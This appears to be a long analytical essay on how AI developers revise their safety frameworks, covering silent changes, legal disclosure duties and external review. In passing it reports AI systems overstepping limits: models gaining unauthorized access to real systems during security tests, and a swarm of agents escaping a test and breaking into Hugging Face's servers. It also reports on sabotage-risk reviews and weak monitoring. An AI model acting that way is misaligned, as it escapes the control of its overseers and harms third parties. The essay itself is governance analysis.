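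Karnofsky's main reply to the critics is that nobody would keep the alternative, an unconditional commitment to pause. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, an unconditional commitment gives the public false assurance, and a company that writes down its conditions is being more honest. He also expects that a lone pause in the current political climate would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity.

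These replies are a reasonable defense of refusing to pause alone, but a much weaker defense of dropping a filter or an outside test that a company could keep without falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's policy now separates plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. A developer that cited a rival's conduct to weaken a protection it could keep while staying competitive would need evidence of substitution like that in the filter example.

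### Using a clause and adding one

Conditions count for more here too if the developer wrote them in advance. To invoke an existing clause, a developer has to claim that something specific has happened, and the commitment still applies in other cases. If it adds the clause only when a commitment is about to bind, it can fit the conditions to its situation. OpenAI added section 4.3 in April 2025, only just early enough for the conditions to mean something. It said then that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that could.

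Readers also have to know that the clause exists. Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards and put the exception in footnote 17. After the 2026 rewrite, a commenter under Karnofsky's post complained that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding and had never said that it depended on other companies. Karnofsky answered that his own writing on these commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. Both accounts can be true, and a reader who relied on the opening summary would have had good reason to feel misled.

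Anthropic replaced its footnote in February 2026 without invoking it. Invoking it would have meant identifying a developer that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The company instead acted on a forecast. It says in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered having Anthropic draft the new policy but hold it back until it had to invoke the footnote. He says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he decided against it. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. That is a serious argument for changing the policy early, but it concerns a flaw in Anthropic's own rules and doesn't depend on what any rival has done.

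OpenAI does not appear to have invoked section 4.3 by December 2026. The first time one of its models crossed a Critical threshold, the company moved toward more protection. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1 and said that the model required stronger safeguards. But rivals' conduct may still have influenced OpenAI without an announcement, because the company already considers it in ordinary assessments. The clause may also change before OpenAI uses it, since the company was rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

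Google DeepMind's use of its sentence is even harder to track, because the company doesn't have to announce it. If DeepMind declined to adopt a protocol because its rivals had not adopted one, outsiders might never learn the reason.

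## Has the developer said what changed and why?

Outsiders can weigh a developer's reason only if the developer publishes it and they can tell which change it explains. The reasons test therefore requires both a justification for changing the framework and a list of every material change, each marked as looser or tighter. Developers often publish the justification without the list.

### Why a reason can come without a list

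Suppose the invented company with the virology threshold makes three changes at once. It raises the threshold from 60 to 75 percent, lowers the standard for its filter from stopping 99 in 100 expert attacks to stopping 95, and drops the outside laboratory. It then announces that, after a year of experience and a new trial, it has updated its thresholds to reflect real-world risk and streamlined its testing. This justification may be true, but readers can't tell from it which way the threshold moved or that the filter standard changed, and they can only guess what happened to the testing.

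A list of the three changes would be more useful, even without reasons. A reader who knew about the trial would see that the trial supports the new threshold but is irrelevant to the filter and the laboratory.

A company can leave changes out of its account without meaning to hide them. Staff describe the revision theme by theme, as they planned it, but rewriting a long document also changes many individual promises that nobody discussed. Zhu compares this to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called structural secrecy, meaning that no single part of a specialised organisation can see everything the whole is doing. A less innocent explanation is that organisations advertise what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen. If structural secrecy were the only cause, companies would have no reason to omit loosened commitments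 more often than tightened ones.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a developer that makes "a material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The duty applies only to large frontier developers, the law's term for the biggest AI companies. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and describe in each one how they update it.

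The provision requires the developer to give a reason for its changes, but not to list them, mark them in the text or keep the old version online. Zhu points out that the law also never defines "material modification".

The 30 days also let a developer act on a change before explaining it. A company could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old threshold would have caught, and explain the change four weeks later. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues put the fines at up to $1 million per violation. A developer about to break a commitment may be able to avoid the fine by changing the commitment first, and this provision requires only that it publish the new text and a justification.

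SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that described a looser threshold as tighter would probably break this rule, but it would be harder to make a case against one that never mentioned the threshold. The law lets developers black out parts of what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Readers will therefore know that a passage has been blacked out, but they may not know when a developer has deleted a sentence between versions.

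The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires slightly more. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only providers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months and include with each update a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Requiring companies to describe how the framework changed is closer to requiring a list of changes than anything in SB 53, but a company could argue that "refined our thresholds" meets the requirement.

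In 2026, New York replaced the original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as bringing the act closer to California's law, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation. New York's duty on revisions is therefore probably similar to California's. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. Developers there will have to publish any material modification to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers don't need to have a framework until January 2028.

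California does not appear to have changed its rule on revisions in 2026. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), but that request concerned security incidents. The legislature also passed two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

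How well the existing duty works will depend partly on how California implements it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. That choice affects revisions too, because a developer with a vague framework can change its practice without revising the text, and so would not have to justify the change.

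### Which document does the law cover?

The two best-known frameworks may fall outside California's duty to explain changes. OpenAI designates a separate document, its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with "changes and justifications for material updates" within 30 days, but the promise covers updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI rewrote section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, the clause about careless rivals, SB 53 might not require it to explain why.

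The same document is also OpenAI's public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code, so the AI Office may see changes that the public cannot.

Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to satisfy SB 53. In the March 2026 entry of the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry identifies what was revised and gives a reason, but it doesn't show whether any tier became harder or easier to reach.

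### How to count silent changes

A silent change is a material change that the developer's account of the revision doesn't identify. Zhu's study of how common such changes are covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven of the twelve had revised their framework at least once, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic published redlines for five of the pairs. Six other pairs came with an itemised changelog and four with a narrative, usually an announcement post. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

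Zhu traced twelve pairs of versions in full, eight with an itemised or narrative account of the changes, plus xAI's four. Zhu compared each pair one commitment at a time, counting as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". A plain statement of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as the strongest kind. Zhu looked for each earlier commitment in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a list of recommendations. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments. The whole comparison produced 710 entries.

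A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping an item after "for example" is not. Only the company's own publications count as its account of what changed and why, which excludes anything employees write in a personal capacity, however informative.

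For every material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn about it.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 140 |
| Partially announced | Something changed in this commitment or its class, but not what, or which way | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence" | 134 |
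| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause, and mentioned this in none of its twelve changelog items | 118 |

The silent revision rate comes in two forms, which differ in how they treat the partially announced changes:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
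- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The eight pairs with an account contain 392 material changes (140 + 134 + 118). The strict rate is 64 percent ((118 + 134) ÷ 392), and the lenient rate is 30 percent (118 ÷ 392).

The strict rate is the better guide for the reasons test. A reader who knows that Microsoft adjusted a schedule, but not whether reviews became more or less frequent, can't judge whether the reason fits the change. The lenient rate measures only how often a careful reader would not know where to look.

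Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company describes a change in one general phrase, one unannounced change counts as three when the affected passage is split into three commitments. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the account identified even one change in it. Under this generous rule, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

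### Which changes go unmentioned

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. (Weakenings were also much more common.) Structural secrecy doesn't predict this gap between the two rates. Zhu thinks it fits better with organisations that present themselves to outsiders differently from how they behave internally, but declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

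The difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading, under which developers failed to mention 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. But they described 37 percent of weakenings in terms too general to reveal the change, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind did this when it dropped "2x" and announced "sharpened" capability levels. A reader looking for loosened commitments should therefore start with the vaguest phrases in the announcement.

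The statistical support for the difference is moderate. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, but the test assumes that every change is independent, and changes in the same revision share an author and a style of announcement. Zhu avoids the test in the main comparison of formats for this reason. The difference runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which is more reassuring, although four of the eight contain four or fewer strengthenings each.

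The format of the account made only a modest difference. On the strict reading, narrative accounts left 70 percent of material changes silent, and itemised changelogs left 61 percent. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight pairs "narrative", and about 13 percent gave a difference at least as large. Length didn't help much either. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, yet it left two-thirds of the material changes silent.

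Zhu concludes that listing more separate items helps. Across the eight pairs, the number of items has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the strict rate, so longer lists tend to go with less silence. But with only eight pairs, a correlation that size can easily arise by chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes. These data are therefore weak evidence that a fuller list leaves less out, though the idea is plausible.

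Part of the evidence for redlines is true by definition, since a redline marks every edit. As a check, Zhu traced one revision that Anthropic had redlined, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy. The redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's changelog and version history alone would have left two of them undisclosed.

### Should developers have to list every change?

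Zhu proposes a legal duty to publish a list of changes that readers can check against the text. On this view, existing law gets the duty slightly wrong because it requires developers to explain their changes but not to say exactly what they changed.

Developers' silence about changes has not decreased since SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed since. Zhu doesn't treat this as proof that the law failed. It is also a poor test of the law because more than a third of the changes in the later group come from Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the document Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53.

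Zhu also writes that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty "mechanically", but this is only partly right because a redline doesn't label the direction of a change. Anthropic did not state anywhere the direction of two of the five changes in the redline that Zhu traced. A redline also mixes important edits with trivial ones. Six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial, such as a new date or version number. A short list of changes is easier to read, but the developer decides what goes on it, so it is best to publish both and let readers check the list against the redline.

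A duty to list each weakened commitment in public could discourage companies from making precise ones. A company that promises only to test "regularly" could go from testing every three months to every six without having to list the change. To prevent this, regulators would also have to set a minimum level of detail for frameworks.

### How far to trust these numbers

The study has one author, who wrote the rules, made the final decisions and expected to find silent changes. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding and all of the independent checks, and no other human coded any of the changes. Anthropic's own two traced revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing in the study suggests that this skewed the results, but a second human coder or another company's model would have been a useful check.

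The line between a silent change and a partially announced one was hard to draw. When Zhu had a model repeat the coding three times, it used the "partially announced" code far more often than Zhu had. Zhu then re-examined 249 disputed entries and had fresh copies of the model code them blind. This lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

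Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. But the strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent under these models' codes, close to the 58 percent under Zhu's. We can therefore be fairly confident that developers' accounts fail to identify roughly half to two-thirds of material changes. We should be less confident in the lenient rate because it has already changed a lot once.

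Nobody has made a similar count for safety documents in other industries, such as aviation or pharmaceuticals, so it is also unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

### How outsiders can check

The reasons test is the easiest of the five for outsiders to apply, because everything it concerns is supposed to be public. Someone with both versions of the commitment can compare them by computer, decide which differences are material, and check whether the developer's account mentions each one. This used to be slow. AI models can now do most of the first pass, as they did for Zhu, but a person still has to judge the doubtful cases.

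Software finds every difference but is less good at identifying which ones matter. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a change that a tracking service recorded on OpenAI's new framework page in July 2026. Two sentences had changed because OpenAI had removed the title from the opening line and added a loading indicator. The tracker rated the change low in severity and neutral in direction. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu credits it with documenting the problem, though it doesn't calculate a rate.

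Checking a change requires the old text, which companies don't always keep easy to find. Zhu recovered fourteen documents from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, and published a digital fingerprint of every file so that others can confirm they have the same text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But when Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers. The framework then no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones, so two people could accurately cite version 1.1 and disagree about what Meta had promised.

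A commitment can also move to another document, where it may be weaker. Anyone who compares only the old and new versions of the framework will think the developer has dropped it. Zhu found eight such moves, and on the strict reading, developers failed to identify six of them in their accounts.

Sometimes the old text is no longer available. Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its website by the time Zhu looked for them. Unless somebody saved a copy, readers can't compare the texts to see which way the risk tiers moved in March 2026.

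A revision meets the reasons test if the developer gives reasons, identifies every material change, and says whether each one loosens or tightens the commitment. A redline with reasons is also enough, since readers can usually work out the direction of each change themselves. A revision with reasons but an incomplete list of changes partly meets the test. A revision with no account at all of what changed or why, like each of xAI's, does not meet it. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, outsiders cannot check whether the list is complete.

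### Can a good writer pass the test in bad faith?

Critics can fairly object that judging a developer by its stated reasons measures drafting skill and reveals little about motive. A competent lawyer can write a plausible justification for almost any change, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's Frontier Governance Framework.

A plausible justification is generally weak evidence that a developer loosened a commitment in good faith, because developers acting in bad faith can usually offer one too. Suppose 95 percent of developers acting in good faith and 85 percent of those acting in bad faith publish a reason that sounds sensible. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a revision was honest should raise that estimate to only 53 percent after reading such a reason.

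A full list of changes, published voluntarily, is stronger evidence of good faith because a backslider has more to lose by publishing it. Suppose 60 percent of honest revisers would publish one but only 20 percent of backsliders would. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer was honest should then raise that to 75 percent. This advantage would disappear if the law required every developer to publish a list, since backsliders would then publish one too.

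But a list of changes is useful even when it reveals nothing about its author's motives. Once the invented company has admitted that it dropped the outside laboratory, anyone can ask what the company had learned about the laboratory's work and whether the change came just before a launch. People would be much less likely to ask if the company had only announced that it was streamlining its testing. Critics can use Meta's entry about its high-risk models to identify exactly which promise to argue about, and can quote Meta's own description of the change, although the entry doesn't settle whether Meta loosened that commitment in good faith.

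## Who examined the change before it took effect?

A developer can list every change, give a reason for each, and still leave out the evidence against one of them. Outsiders can't find that evidence by comparing versions of the commitment. The review test is therefore whether someone independent of the developer examined the change, preferably while there was still time to alter it.

Knowing who reviewed a revision, what they saw, and what would have happened if they had objected is more useful than knowing only that a review took place. Almost any developer can say that one did, since two executives reading a draft is a kind of review.

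### A ladder of review

Suppose again that the invented company wants to raise its virology threshold from 60 to 75 percent, lower the standard for its filter and drop the outside laboratory. The table lists six groups that could examine these changes, starting with the one that management controls most easily.

| Who examines the change | What they can catch | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
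| Management | Mistakes and contradictions, such as a threshold that none of the company's tests can measure | A change that is bad for safety but convenient for management |
| The board or a special trust | A change meant to rescue a launch date, if members think to ask about the launch | Anything management leaves out of the board papers |
| Staff who get notice of the proposal | False claims about the company's own work, such as that the laboratory never found anything | Problems that nobody feels safe raising |
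| The public, with time to comment | Silent changes, vague wording and published research that the company overlooked | Anything that depends on unpublished results |
| An outside reviewer who gives advice | Unpublished evidence that doesn't support the change | Evidence the company doesn't hand over |
| An outside reviewer whose objection delays the change | The same problems, in time to fix them | Evidence the company doesn't hand over |

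Outside review doesn't make internal review unnecessary, because an outside reviewer with two weeks and a folder of documents may know less about the laboratory's work than the engineer who managed its contract.

The power to delay a change matters most when a launch is close. If the company raises the threshold in the week that its new model scores 68, an adviser may not have time to object before the release. A 30-day delay would prevent the company from using the change to launch that model on schedule. But delays also hold up good corrections. If a trial showed that models start helping novices at 45 percent, the company should lower its threshold at once and get the review afterwards.

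### Who has to approve a change?

At Anthropic, the board still approves management's proposed changes to the rules. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it can adopt a change that the trust advises against. Since April 2026, however, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers for risk reports.

Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't promise to show staff or the public a draft before then. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the third party could confirm that the board approved a change but not consider whether the board should have approved it.

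People can still criticize a change after it takes effect, and sometimes the developer responds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange from October 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic whose complaints included the February rewrite of the policy. Amodei defended the rewrite, which had by then been in force for eight months, as necessary for flexibility.

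OpenAI describes its update procedure in section 7.1 of its Frontier Governance Framework, "Update and approval process". The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several other executives may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI doesn't say in this section who approves an update, whether the committee and the Irish board see it before it takes effect, or what happens if they object. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts about risks and safeguards, but it doesn't mention them in connection with updates.

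The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause about careless rivals, has a separate procedure for changes. In the 2025 version, proposed changes go from the Safety Advisory Group to OpenAI's leadership for approval, as decisions about safeguards do. A board committee oversees this process.

Google DeepMind has published less about its procedure. Under its February 2025 framework, internal councils approve the company's response when a model reaches a threshold, but the framework does not appear to specify who must approve changes to the framework itself. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, but it did not examine revisions to the companies' rules.

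### Does Anthropic's external review cover changes to its policy?

Someone reviewing a rule change has to judge whether the new rule will protect people as well as the old one, including from models that don't exist yet. This is a different question from whether the company's current models are dangerous given its current safeguards, which is what reviewers of a risk assessment consider. If the invented company's best model scored only 40 percent on the virology questions, a reviewer could correctly conclude that the model is harmless and still not know whether the threshold should be 60 or 75.

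Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy provides for external review only of risk reports. Review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, although that review may be private.

Anthropic sends the report, with only legally necessary redactions, to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to work toward having the external review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

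The reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, how Anthropic could reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They don't have to assess revisions of the policy, but they may comment on them, because they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

Reviewers who read the whole report would also learn about recent revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But all of those changes had taken effect by July 8, so a reviewer's objection could only have led Anthropic to reverse them.

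A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold twice in 2026, which also changed when external review becomes compulsory. The policy did not require anyone outside the company to review either revision.

### What METR's reviews have achieved

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has publicly disagreed with the company. It reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. By March 3, Anthropic had given METR a revised version, and METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change to match. METR went further in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion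 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

The most informative example is from October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That part covers the possibility that AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

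The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

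The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report, however carefully, would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is the strongest argument for having an outsider review changes to the rules as well.

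A developer that cited this review to justify less monitoring would be misusing it, because METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low will weaken as models improve.

Outside review can also help before it begins, while the company is gathering evidence for the reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The search found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set the search had missed that contained a fourth case. A company that had to assemble its evidence about a rule change for an outsider might likewise find a result it had overlooked.

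### Who chooses the reviewers, and what can they publish?

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor edits after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a favorable review less convincing, because the public might never hear about a review the company blocked.

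METR published two further documents on November 5, under different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information from them, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the missing material was important to its findings. METR also had far more access than in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was therefore based on better evidence, but readers had less chance to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

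Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because publishing a company's research methods could itself increase the danger. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where experts who saw everything might disagree.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can evidently be less sure than the company that a model is below a threshold. This makes it more worrying that Anthropic itself decides whether a model is capable enough to require external review.

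Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Amodei's promise in September to give ongoing, "employee-like" access to evaluators such as METR, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

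The objection about authority is the stronger one. Unlike a bank, which can't end its supervision over findings it dislikes, a developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reports more than once, which partly answers the objection about social ties. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. It allows ordinary friendships, which would be hard to rule out in a field this small.

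Even a fully independent reviewer might lack good methods for assessing the change. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Parts of a rule change are easier to review. An outsider can already see that the invented company has dropped its laboratory, and can count the weaknesses in the laboratory's reports. Whether 75 percent is a safe threshold is harder to judge, and Cotra's objection applies fully to that question.

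### Will staff speak up?

Outside reviewers depend partly on what employees tell them, and employees may be the first to notice that a company's stated reason for a change is false. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can speak.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9 the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

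The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported hearing that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

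In their letter, the researchers also warn that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. These two bodies also have roles in OpenAI's procedure for changing its frameworks, and they would be less useful if staff stopped bringing problems to them.

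Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. Either way, staff may become more cautious if they don't know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by writing down what employees may share with evaluators and whose permission they need.

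Fear can undo much of the benefit of showing a proposal to many people. Suppose 200 employees read the invented company's draft, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of spotting and reporting a problem. The chance that at least one reports a problem is 98 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance that anyone reports one falls to 33 percent.

Anthropic promises to protect staff who report that it may have broken its policy, and lets them report anonymously. It also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who thinks a proposed change to the policy is dangerous has no breach to report, because the company is still following its policy if the board approves the change properly.

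### What an outsider can check

The procedure a developer has promised to follow and the date it published the new version are usually public. If the developer released an outside review that it commissioned, anyone can see who the reviewers were and whether they finished before the change took effect. METR's statements about access and redactions are a good model for such a review because they show what the evaluators saw and what power the company had over the text.

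Outsiders normally can't see what the board asked, whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised against a change, or how many employees objected. They also won't know if the developer first approached another reviewer and decided not to use them when they seemed likely to object.

A revision meets the review test if an independent reviewer examined the change itself before it took effect, had access to the evidence behind it, and published a conclusion. It partly meets the test if the only examiner with some independence was a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or if the developer commissioned an outside review that came too late to affect the change. It does not meet the test if only executives and an ordinary board approved it. If a developer says it consulted outside experts but doesn't name them or publish what they concluded, the verdict is "impossible to check from outside".

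## Does the developer tighten as readily as it loosens?

The two-way test is whether a developer that loosens its commitments in response to evidence also tightens them when evidence points that way. It applies to the developer's whole record as well as to its latest revision, because a reviewer can approve each revision and still miss a pattern in them. Suppose the company with the virology threshold loosens one commitment a year for five years, each time citing a respectable finding. Each change might pass on its own, but anyone who reads all five will wonder why the company never found a commitment that was too lax.

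### Why honest revisions should go both ways

Suppose a company sets its threshold at its best estimate of the score at which models start to help novices. It thinks this point is equally likely to be 50 or 70, so it chooses 60 and plans a trial to find out. The trial is then equally likely to lead it to raise or lower the threshold. If it were 90 percent confident that the answer was 70, its best estimate would already be 68, and it should set the threshold there now. An honest company can't plan to loosen a commitment, because its estimate should already include any evidence it fully expects to see.

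If each revision is equally likely to loosen or tighten a commitment, the probability of five loosenings in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. A developer that loosens four times out of five would produce the same run 33 percent of the time, about ten times as often.

But the rule is about averages, so it doesn't require a developer to tighten as often as it loosens. As *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a high chance of weak evidence one way can balance a low chance of strong evidence the other way. Suppose each yearly trial has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing alarming, which justifies raising the threshold by 2 points, and a 10 percent chance of finding something serious, which justifies lowering it by 18. The average change is zero, but an honest company would still have a 59 percent chance of raising its threshold five years in a row.

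The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about personal estimates of the danger from AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In one example, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 42 percent but has an 80 percent chance of becoming more worried when a future model arrives. This is consistent because a disappointing model would lower the estimate four times as much as an impressive one would raise it. Carlsmith also argues that people who think disaster is unlikely should generally expect to grow less worried as evidence comes in.

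A developer that sincerely believes its models are safe should therefore expect to loosen its commitments slightly many times, and to tighten them substantially during a period of serious bad news. Outsiders can learn more from how it responds to bad news than from how often it loosens commitments in quiet years.

### Mistakes that nobody looks for

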